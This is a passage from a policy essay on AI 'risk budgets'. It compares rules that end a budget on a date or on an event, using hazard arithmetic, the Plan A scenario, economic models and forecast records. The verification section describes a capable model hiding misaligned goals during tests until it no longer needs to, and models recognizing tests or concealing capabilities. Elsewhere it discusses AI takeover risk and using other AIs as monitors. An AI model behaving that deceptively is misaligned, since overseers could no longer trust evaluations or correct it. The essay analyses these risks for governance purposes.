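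If all the danger came from steps (step hazard), the true risk would be 50 percent at either speed, but an assessor who stopped at month 18 would record only 29 percent for the slower path. The fixed date would make delay look like a reduction in risk. If all the danger came from operation (state hazard), the same assessor would record 50 percent for both paths and miss that delay raises the slower path's total risk to 75 percent.

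The reason for slowing down is to learn something. If safety work lowered both hazards on the slower path by a third, the total hazard would return to 1.386 and the two paths would be equally dangerous. If it halved them, the slower path would carry a 65 percent risk, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

That comparison makes the slower path look slightly better than it is, because researchers working through a frantic 18 months would learn something too. Suppose instead that both hazards decline steadily over time, however fast developers move. The slower path would then be safer only if the hazards halved about every eleven months or faster. If they halved every six months, the slower path would carry a 39 percent risk and the faster one 44 percent.

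It also matters which hazard the safety work reduces. If researchers eliminated the step hazard on the slower path but left the state hazard unchanged, the total would still be 1.386. The risk would fall only to 75 percent, the same as going at full speed without the safety work. So governments that slow development to wait for a safety result also have to make the systems already in use safer, or run fewer of them.

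The same applies to a halt that lasts for decades. With no new advances there is no step hazard, only the risk from operating today's AI. If that risk were almost zero, the world could wait indefinitely for a safety result. But at even a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe a year, forty years of waiting would use up about three-quarters of a 10 percent budget before anyone took the next step.

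## Rules that combine a date with an event

A legislature that can't decide between a date and an event can write both into the rule. It then has to specify how they interact, which matters most when the event comes much earlier or later than expected.

The simplest combination ends the budget on the date or at the event, whichever comes first. Companies know the longest the limits could last, and an early success in safety research would end them sooner. But if the research takes forty years and the date is set at ten, the limits end with the problem unsolved, just as they would under a date alone.

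If the budget ends on the date or the event, whichever comes later, the date sets its minimum length. If the date is in year ten, a company that announces a breakthrough in year two is still bound by the limits for eight more years, which gives other researchers time to find any flaw in the claim. If the event hasn't happened by year ten, the limits stay until it does, even if that means they never end.

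A legislature can also schedule a review. It might end the budget whenever the event happens, and set a backstop date on which reviewers must reexamine the rule if the event hasn't happened. If the limits ended automatically on the backstop date, this would be the same as the "whichever comes first" rule. Or the legislature might set a closing date that reviewers can postpone. The table compares the four rules, using a date ten years away.

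| Rule | Event in year 5 | Event in year 10 | Event in year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever comes first | Ends in year 5 | Ends in year 10 | Ends in year 10 |
| Whichever comes last | Ends in year 10 | Ends in year 10 | Ends in year 40 |
| Event, with a backstop review in year 10 | Ends in year 5 | Ends in year 10 | Continues after year 10 unless reviewers end it |
| Ten-year date, extendable on review | Ends in year 10 | Ends in year 10 | Ends in year 10 unless reviewers extend it |

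The two rules that include a review differ mainly in what happens if the reviewers can't agree. The limits stay in place under a backstop review but end under an extendable date.

Whether a budget should end on the earlier or the later of the date and the event depends on the kind of event. If the event is a safety result, the later one gives more protection, because the limits can't end before researchers have the result. If the event is a capability level, the earlier one makes more sense, because once systems reach that level, the assessor's estimate for weaker systems is out of date and the next budget should open.

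The way a rule combines the date and the event also determines how quickly developers can use up the budget. If the budget ends at whichever comes first, the horizon can't exceed ten years, so a 10 percent budget allows a steady hazard rate of 1.05 percent a year. If it ends at whichever comes last, the horizon has no maximum, so no steady rate is certain to stay within the budget. Suppose the event has an even chance of happening within ten years, and its chance of happening in any given year, if it hasn't happened already, stays constant. The horizon would then average about seven years under the first rule and about seventeen under the second, with a one-in-four chance that the second would run for more than twenty years.

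### The Iran nuclear deal and the EU's AI Act

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a Transition Day, when the European Union would end its remaining nuclear sanctions and Iran would seek to ratify a stricter inspection agreement. That day would come eight years after the deal's adoption in October 2015 or when the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use, whichever came first.

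The event gave Iran a reason to satisfy the inspectors early, and the date protected Iran if the inspectors tried to keep the sanctions in force forever by never being satisfied. A country that suspected its rival of using AI safety tests to hold it back might ask for the same protection. But the date also meant that the sanctions were due to end after eight years even if the inspectors still had doubts. The agency never reached its conclusion, so the date came first, in October 2023. By then the deal had largely collapsed, and the European Union kept its sanctions.

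The duties that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into products that already had their own safety rules, the delay would be twelve months and the latest start date would be August 2028. In the 2026 negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states' governments both preferred to drop the readiness test and keep the two dates, so that companies would know when the duties began.

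Under the European backstop, the duties would have taken effect even if the Commission had never confirmed the standards. The closing date of a risk budget, however, ends a set of protections. To get the same protection from a risk budget, legislators would have to make the limits continue by default and require a decision to end them.

### The restart in AI 2040

The date in the title of the AI 2040 scenario, which AI Futures Project also calls Plan A, is provisional. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* that development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Richard Ngo, who critiqued the plan while the group was writing it, recommended removing the dates so that readers would not fixate on 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, disagreed, arguing that a story like this needs dates and that critics would have complained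 first about their absence.

Kokotajlo explained the plan's timetable in the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States and China would reach their deal in 2029. Companies would then stop training new models for about six months while engineers set up equipment that lets each country verify what the other is doing. Existing data centers could keep serving customers during that time.

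Training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which *Introducing Plan A* describes both countries raising at the same time and rate. Under the deal, companies reach AI as good as top human experts in the mid-2030s, instead of in 2030 as they would have without it, and then halt. (Kokotajlo also dates this second halt to the late 2030s.) During the halt, companies stop raising capability but keep making copies of the systems they have, and the economy grows so fast that governments limit it to about one doubling a year.

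The halt is for alignment research. At first the researchers don't trust the AI systems, so they use other companies' systems to monitor everything the AIs do. They then adjust the training until the AIs are honest as far as anyone can tell, though without proof that they would stay honest in untested situations. Vast numbers of these AIs work on methods that would come with such a proof. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but finds it plausible that a billion cooperative AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could finish in a few years.

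In Plan A, the halt continues past its target date if governments haven't solved the relevant problems. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the governments in the story go ahead because they have solved them, and that otherwise "they could have just kept delaying". Plan A is therefore a pause that ends on an event, with a target date that keeps the work moving.

The event is less clearly defined than the timetable. Alexander's account contains two tests. The first is met around 2040, when people are "very certain" that the expert-level systems are fully aligned, and governments give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. The second test, for building superintelligence, is stricter and requires an alignment method that would provably work on something far more capable. By that stage the AI systems themselves are advising on whether the method is ready. Neither Alexander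 nor Kokotajlo puts a number on "very certain", so an assessor with a 10 percent budget could not tell from their accounts whether a restart would fit within it.

No world regulator exists to apply either test, so each government regulates its own companies and decides what they may build. The companies must publish how they train their models, so other governments can see what a rival is about to approve and object, bargain or threaten. As a last resort, governments can destroy computing power. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, quotes an arrangement in which China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each can act against the other's if the deal dissolves.

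Kokotajlo describes how a disputed restart might go. A few years into the deal, a new American president favors faster AI, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and some American companies say they can now reach superintelligence safely. Other governments find the evidence less convincing. If they are frightened enough, they destroy the data centers. If they think the risk probably won't come to anything, they may hesitate to wreck the world economy over it, and the United States goes ahead.

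So in practice a country can restart when its own regulators approve and no rival is alarmed enough to accept the consequences of stopping it. Those consequences grow worse through the 2030s, as economies come to depend on the data centers. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe might make governments act in 2031 but not in 2039. Kokotajlo accepts that governments could back down in this way, though he considers even that outcome much better than the present race. His greatest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous system because they believe it is safe. He thinks this is most likely early in the deal, when they have had the least time to learn.

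Allowing more waiting also has drawbacks. Kokotajlo wants computing power to keep growing during the slowdown, partly because a safe method of building AI might need ten times as much of it. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down and the data centers survived, the race would resume with roughly ten thousand times the computing power, and each further year of waiting would add more. Waiting would also use up more of the risk budget, because the expert-level systems would keep running.

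Plan A sets a target of about a decade largely because of how long its authors expect a deal to last. They take seriously an alternative, Plan S, in which governments stop making AI more capable straight away, but they think even a well-run version "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". In the best versions, they write, governments would accept that the deal will end someday, give the world several years to plan, and then resume making AI more capable. Kokotajlo said he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that such deals could hold for decades. A reader who expects the deal to last could accept everything else in Plan A and still reject 2040 as too soon.

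### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Plan A at least has a target, but the economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) supports a rule without one. Under that rule, a regulator keeps revising the limit as evidence arrives and never announces a date or event that will end it. In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a new technology. Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. People learn about it by using it on a larger scale, which is risky because the firm can't scale it back down, and also by waiting, which delays the benefits.

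The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less than society about harm, or more about success. The regulator doesn't know how large either gap is, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

To find it, the regulator first works out what to do if it controlled the technology directly, using only its own information. It chooses the scale ℓₜ in each period t to maximize

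E [ Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, ℓₜ) ]

where the sum runs from the first period to the last, μₜ is the current probability that the technology is beneficial, V is the expected benefit to society minus the expected harm, and β is a number below 1 that gives later periods less weight. The scale can rise or stay the same but never fall. The regulator then makes the resulting path a legal maximum. The firm may go slower without penalty but may not go faster, and the maximum for each period depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

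Suppose that scaling up brings a gain of 1 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 3 if it is harmful. At 70 percent confidence that it is beneficial, the expected result is a loss of 0.2, so the regulator keeps the current limit. If a year of testing raises that confidence to 80 percent, the expected result is a gain of 0.2, and the regulator may raise the limit. The break-even point is 75 percent, though a regulator who expected useful news soon would require higher confidence before raising the limit.

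Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no policy gives a better guarantee than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than to control the technology itself. Because this case is possible, no policy can guarantee more than direct control would achieve. The speed limit guarantees that much because a firm that is keener than society to expand will hold back voluntarily only if it has learned something worrying or sees a benefit in waiting for news, and society then has reason to hold back too.

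Their second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to the policy. A regulator that announces a tax or a deadline might later find that another policy would be at least as good in every case and better in some. Among the policies with the best guarantee, the speed limit is the only one for which this never happens, whatever the firm has done in the meantime. A regulator with unchanged aims would therefore have no reason to abandon the speed limit, even without a law requiring it. The proof of this result assumes that the technology can have only a finite number of levels. The theorems also hold if waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe, provided the regulator allows for this when setting the limit.

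This is a good argument against promising to lift the limits on a certain day. A closing date is one of the policies available to the regulator, and its guarantee can't be better than that of a limit that follows the evidence. The argument is weaker against having any end at all, because the model has a fixed last period and the proof of the second theorem works backward from it.

Several of the other assumptions fit AI poorly. One is that there is only one firm, so a regulator who waits never has to worry about a rival company or country overtaking it. Another is that enforcement is perfect, since the penalty for breaking the limit is infinite. A third is that the regulator's aims never change, which leaves out a new government that would abandon the limit because it cares more about growth. A fourth is that scaling up is irreversible. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published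 it, but a company can withdraw one that runs only on its own servers.

The regulator in the model also has no risk budget. It weighs harm against benefit and will accept a large chance of catastrophe if the benefit is large enough. At the 75 percent break-even point in the illustration, there is a one-in-four chance that the technology is harmful. To refuse any single step with more than a 10 percent chance of harm, the regulator would have to count the loss as at least nine times the gain. Even then, a series of steps that each passed this test could add up to far more than a 10 percent chance of harm. Legislators who also wanted to cap the total risk would have to do so separately, and Koh and Sanguanmoo do not prove that their speed limit would still be the best policy under such a cap.

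## What happens when the forecast of the dangerous period is wrong

Nobody knows how long the dangerous period of AI development will last, so a legislature that sets a risk budget has to guess. A wrong guess changes how much danger remains when the limits end if the budget ends on a fixed date, or how long the limits last if it ends on a milestone. For example, if the danger takes longer to pass than expected, a fixed date would end the limits too early, while a milestone would keep them in place until the required conditions were met.

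The forecast matters even if the budget ends on a milestone, because someone still has to decide how fast developers may use up the budget.

### A 10 percent budget and three possible lengths

Suppose the dangerous period is equally likely to last 5, 10 or 40 years, and a government with a 10 percent risk budget wants to set a steady hazard rate. It could choose the rate that would use up the budget over the median length of 10 years, the mean of about 18 years, or the maximum of 40 years. The table shows the chance of catastrophe over the whole dangerous period if developers keep to each rate.

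| Steady rate | Danger lasts 5 years | 10 years | 40 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 percent a year, set from the median | 5 percent | 10 percent | 34 percent | 16.5 percent |
| 0.57 percent a year, set from the mean | 3 percent | 6 percent | 21 percent | 9.7 percent |
| 0.26 percent a year, set from the longest case | 1 percent | 3 percent | 10 percent | 4.6 percent |

The median is a poor guide because it ignores how long the longest case is. The government would arrive at the same 1.05 percent if the danger might last 400 years instead of 40. The mean does take the long case into account, and it brings the average chance of catastrophe just under 10 percent. That average is

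P = 1 − E[e^(−hT)]

where h is the yearly hazard rate, T is the length of the dangerous period in years, and E means the average over the possible lengths. At 0.57 percent a year, the chance of surviving is 97 percent if the danger lasts five years, 94 percent if it lasts ten and 79 percent if it lasts forty. Those average to about 90 percent.

Setting the annual risk from the mean length of the dangerous period always keeps the average probability of catastrophe within the budget, whatever lengths are possible. This is because each further year of danger adds slightly less to the total probability than the year before, so a very long case raises the average by less than its length would suggest. But in the forty-year case, the chance of catastrophe is 21 percent, more than twice the budget, and that case accounts for about 70 percent of all the risk.

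The average is still useful to people deciding today, because they don't know which case they are in, and 9.7 percent is the chance of catastrophe given everything they know. But it depends on the odds they gave each case. If the forty-year case had a one-in-two chance instead of one in three, and the other two split the rest, the average would be 12.4 percent at the same rate. The average also stops being reassuring once time has passed. A government that reached year ten with the danger still present would know it was in the forty-year case, with a 16 percent chance of catastrophe over the remaining thirty years.

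Suppose the government allows a 1.05 percent risk of catastrophe a year and closes the budget after ten years. If the danger lasts only five years, companies spend another five under unnecessary limits. If it lasts forty, the assessor stops counting after recording 10 percent, and the next thirty years carry a further 27 percent chance of catastrophe even if developers change nothing. If the budget ended on an event instead, the assessor would keep counting, but developers would have used up the whole budget by year ten and would have to stop suddenly.

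A fixed rate can be no higher than 0.26 percent a year if every case is to stay within the budget. A government that can revise the rate could start at 0.57 percent and, after five years, divide what is left of the budget by the average time the danger might still last. The rate would drop to 0.38 percent in year five and, if the danger was still there, to 0.19 percent in year ten. The chance of catastrophe would be 3, 5 or 10 percent, depending on the case. But in year ten, companies would have to accept a limit one third of the original, probably while running far more capable systems.

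### The cap of 1 percent per company per month

The best-known figure for an AI risk cap, 1 percent per company per month, comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation that AI Futures Project published in August 2026. In one of its four options, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. The group considers this option the best if the government does it well, but also the hardest to do well.

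The group derived the 1 percent figure from an example. It supposed that AI development at full speed would take 18 months to go from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. It put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during those months at 75 percent. It estimated that the United States could use assessors and a cap to reduce this to around 40 percent while staying ahead of China. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which, divided among 18 months and three leading companies, gives 0.95 percent per company per month.

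So the cap depends on a forecast of how long the danger will last. The illustrative calculation below assumes that three companies run a constant risk of 1 percent a month.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 percent |
| 18 months | 42 percent |
| 30 months | 60 percent |
| 60 months | 84 percent |

The example's 18 months assumes development at full speed, but a cap is supposed to slow development, so the dangerous period could last longer. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If the United States used that whole year, the period would last 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe at the cap would rise from 40 to 60 percent. Keeping it at 40 percent would require a cap a little under 0.6 percent. Adding a fourth company at the cap would raise the chance of catastrophe over 18 months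 from 42 to 52 percent.

Companies would not reach the monthly cap every month. AI Futures Project expects less risk early on and more later, so it would set the cap higher than the 1 percent average. It would also adjust the cap to events, relaxing it if China sped up and tightening it if China regulated its own companies. That may be a sensible strategy, but it makes the permitted risk depend on what a rival does, and there is no limit on total risk to restrict how far the cap can be relaxed.

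The group thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades, instead of the single year that the United States could spare alone. If three companies each kept running a 1 percent risk a month, they would have a 97 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. A monthly cap that lasts until an event, with no limit on total risk, therefore becomes less safe the longer the event takes to happen. Under a total budget of 10 percent, the same three companies would have to stop after three and a half months.

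### How far the forecasts differ and how fast they move

AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts every few months, and they changed a lot in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. By early August, the group members' medians ranged from 2027 to 2030. Later that month, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their dates only slightly earlier and said they felt somewhat more confident in them.

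That confidence lasted less than three months. The group calculated from METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts had given that less than a 4 percent chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expected that 2027 would bring a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts before 2028.

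Brendan Halstead's forecast changed substantially between August and November. In the August update from AI Futures Project, Halstead gave a one-in-five chance that even the Automated Coder would not arrive before 2035. A legislature that consulted Halstead in both months could reasonably have chosen very different closing dates each time.

The group's scenarios have also been too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario AI 2027. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

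Other forecasters still disagree widely. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), the Google DeepMind co-founder gave a provisional 65 percent chance that AI able to do the mental tasks people typically can would arrive before 2028. Two days later, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation was 2040. Legg and Erdil were forecasting different milestones, so they disagree less than the dates suggest. Still, if a budget ran from 2027 to 2036, most of the danger might fall inside it on Legg's forecast, while Erdil's median date for full automation is about four years after it would end.

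Past forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

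Forecasters have done well over shorter periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. Forecasts for several other tests were also close, although the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. A legislature choosing a date ten years away needs forecasts that stay accurate for much longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) collected four forecasts for human-level or transformative AI, and three of them gave even odds by 2040 or 2041. A date that looked cautious given those forecasts would look different now.

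A wrong starting date does as much damage as a wrong length. Suppose a government opens a ten-year risk budget of 10 percent, expecting only the last five years to be dangerous, and allows a hazard rate of 2.1 percent a year once the danger begins. If the danger begins at once, ten years at that rate carry a 19 percent chance of catastrophe. If it begins after ten years, the assessor records no risk, and the budget closes just as the danger starts. A budget that ends on a milestone would still be open when the late danger arrived, but if the danger began at once, it would run out after five years and developers would have to stop.

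These forecasts estimate when more capable AI will arrive, not when the danger will end. Those from AI Futures Project assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, which a risk budget is meant to prevent. When the danger ends also depends on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Promising a cap and a deadline together

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who makes two promises before knowing how well safety research works. One is to cap risk. The other is to meet a deadline, under which each level of AI capability must arrive no more than twelve months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival would overtake by then. Gan's deadline limits development delay rather than closing a risk budget, but a regulator who makes both promises faces the same problem as a legislature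 that wants safety by a certain date.

The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. An AI lab divides its computing power among paying customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed those get 45, 50 and 5 percent, and the total doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

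λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here λ is the hazard rate, h is the state hazard of running the current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of added capability, and v is the speed at which capability rises. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The regulator doesn't know how much a month of safety research adds to S, which Gan calls the productivity of research. Gan's central case sets productivity at 1, so a month of research at the usual 5 percent share reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

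At full speed in this scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, because AI becomes much more capable and much more dangerous near the end. Small errors in a date would then be very costly. A budget that closed in month 15, three months early, would record about a 29 percent chance of catastrophe and miss a further 65 percent chance in the months that followed. (These two figures are an illustration based on Gan's numbers.)

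The cap in the scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The hardest model to bring under it is the last one. With no safety knowledge, that model's state hazard alone would be 2.82 a month, which means that catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. This is 57 times the cap, so S has to reach the natural logarithm of 57, about 4.05. A lab that put all its computing power into safety research could add at most 0.236 a month in the central case. If a is the productivity, c is the cap and h₁ is the last model's state hazard, the time needed is at least

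T = ln(h₁ / c) / (0.236 × a)

In the central case this comes to 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If productivity is below 0.57, safety research takes longer than 30 months even in this best case, and no rule makes it possible to keep both promises.

Meeting that minimum isn't enough, since a lab that spends everything on safety never builds the next model. Gan therefore works out a schedule in which the lab puts all its computing power into safety research for twelve months, then follows its original full-speed development plan a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the research that would have taken 50 percent of the total takes 12.5 percent, and the rest can go to safety. With this schedule, the lab can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show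 whether any schedule would work.

At a productivity of 0.69, the schedule leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the central case. But customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If better evidence about safety research let a regulator rule out any productivity below 1, the regulator could have the lab spend only seven and a half months on safety first. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent over five years, and the chance of catastrophe would again be about 8 percent.

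The risk is low because Gan's schedule keeps the hazard far below the cap until the last few months. The cap alone gives little protection, since a lab that ran at the cap for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly but would have the same problem with the deadline. At a productivity of 0.69, the schedule would fit within a 10 percent budget with about two percentage points to spare.

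### Which of the numbers are judgments

The scenario's main inputs are AI Futures Project's judgments: the 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent risks, the three companies and the one-year lead over China. Gan chose most of the other inputs as illustrations, including the lab's division of computing power and the even split between state hazard and step hazard. The central value for productivity comes from assuming that the regulation that cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent works like a twelve-month pause at the start. Gan presents the results as what those judgments imply, not as estimates of the real danger.

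Many people would start from a lower risk. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gives a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The productivity thresholds don't change when the scenario is run at lower figures, because Gan lowers the cap in the same proportion. If a regulator kept the cap at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk was 25 percent, the minimum productivity would drop from 0.57 to about 0.35 (an illustration using Gan's formula). In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan tests a different policy, in which customers give up computing power for safety research while AI development continues at the same pace. That policy cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent.

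The model also assumes that what researchers learn from today's AI will still apply to much stronger AI. If half of that knowledge became useless, Gan's schedule would need a productivity above 1. The model includes no danger after AI outperforms top experts, because it assumes that such AI, if people still control it, can help make its successors safe.

Research productivity is the input that matters most, and according to Gan nobody has measured it. Guesses vary widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* supposed in 2022 that a year of alignment research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, starting from 50 percent, which is about 3 percent of the hazard. In Gan's central case, a year of research at the usual share removes 64 percent of the hazard. A higher figure is plausible now, because the 2022 guess described a small field without much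 help from AI. But if the true figure were close to the old guess, a regulator could not keep both this cap and this deadline.

A regulator who can't rule out low productivity should therefore decide in advance whether to let a lab exceed the cap or miss the deadline. In Gan's simulations, when a lab slows down just enough to stay under the cap, development runs 12 months late in the central case, 25 months late at half that productivity and 52 months late at a quarter of it. An event-ended budget works this way, and 52 months is more than four times as long as the rival is supposed to need.

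Like an end date, a rule that fixes how the lab divides its computing power keeps the schedule the same but lets the danger vary. Under one such rule, capability research gets 7.7 percent of computing power and safety research gets 25 percent, and the lab finishes in month 30 whether or not the safety research works. If the safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe is about five percentage points higher than at full speed, because the lab has spent an extra year running dangerous systems.

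The cap is sometimes the less safe of the two. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, Gan finds that fixed shares of this kind lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the cap's effect ranges from lowering it by 74 points to raising it by 24. In the main scenario the hazard doesn't reach the cap until month 13, so most of the delay comes late, when each extra month of running the systems is most dangerous.

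Holding to the deadline would also have a drawback. If safety research were a quarter as productive as in the central case, the hazard from AI that outperforms top experts would still be about ten times the cap at the deadline, even if a lab had put every chip into safety research for all 30 months.

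## Whether anyone can tell that the event has happened

A budget that ends on an event withstands a bad forecast better than one that ends on a date, but only if the assessor can recognize the event. Even an honest assessor might miss the event, which would keep developers under limits they no longer need. The assessor might also say the event has happened when it hasn't, and then the limits would end and nobody would count the risk any more, though the danger would continue.

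### Safety results and hidden failures

An assessor who ends a risk budget because of a safety result has to establish that the method behind it works and that developers are using it. Inspectors can check its use, but it is harder to establish that the method works, because a test only shows how a model behaves during the test.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that some failures may become obvious only after it is too late to fix them. A capable model whose goals differ from its developers' might realize that they differ and hide it until it no longer needs to. Safe and dangerous models would then get the same test results, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them. A bank would have a similar problem if it tested a cashier's honesty by watching the cashier count money in front of the manager.

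Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that the models have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognize tests more often, than the company believes. Either would weaken the evidence for the report's conclusion.

Failures that don't require a model to deceive anyone can also go unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and lowered its earlier assessment of protection against known chemical and biological weapons.

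Outside reviewers can help only as far as their access allows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on METR's behalf, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who see only a company's report can spot a weak argument, but they are unlikely to find a fault that the company missed.

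Assessors also cannot wait for a track record. AI Futures Project points out that checking afterward is useless when a single failure is irreversible, so assessors have to predict the risk of systems that are still changing. Any declaration that AI is safe would therefore be partly a forecast.

### Agreements that governments sign but do not keep

Anyone can see that governments have signed an agreement, but it may not take effect for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and 187 countries have signed it. It is still not in force because 44 countries named in the treaty must all ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

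Countries can also break a treaty that is in force. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, ran a large secret weapons program until its collapse. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the violations in 1992.

A limit on AI training may be easier to check than a ban on biological weapons, because training needs many chips. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo expects the first verification equipment to cost a few billion dollars and later equipment to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. These are estimates from someone who favors a deal, and engineers still have to build and test much of the equipment.

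Even with good equipment, a clean inspection is limited evidence that a country has no hidden project. Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of running one, and inspectors would have a 30 percent chance of finding it in any year. After one clean year, the chance that a project exists is still about 7 percent. After three, it is just under 4 percent. A closing event that required three clean years would therefore be much safer than one that required only a signature. But these figures depend on how often inspectors find hidden projects, which they can't learn by counting the ones they have found. Governments could measure this by hiding a few practice sites and counting how many the inspectors find.

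### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

It can be hard to verify that a model has reached a capability level, although this seems the easiest event to check because developers already test their models constantly. In 2026, Anthropic and METR spent months trying to establish whether the company had crossed a threshold of this kind. Crossing that threshold triggers extra precautions rather than ending any limits, but an assessor deciding whether to close a budget would face the same difficulty.

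The threshold appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

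Anthropic had already had to clarify what it was measuring. It says that readers could have taken an earlier version to mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. A budget that closed when researchers became twice as productive could end long before one that closed when the pace of progress doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of capabilities requires better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power supplies the rest of the progress. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the speed-up required today at perhaps ten times, because the easy discoveries are made first. In informal polls, Anthropic's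 staff said that AI made them about twelve times faster.

METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it cited had too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

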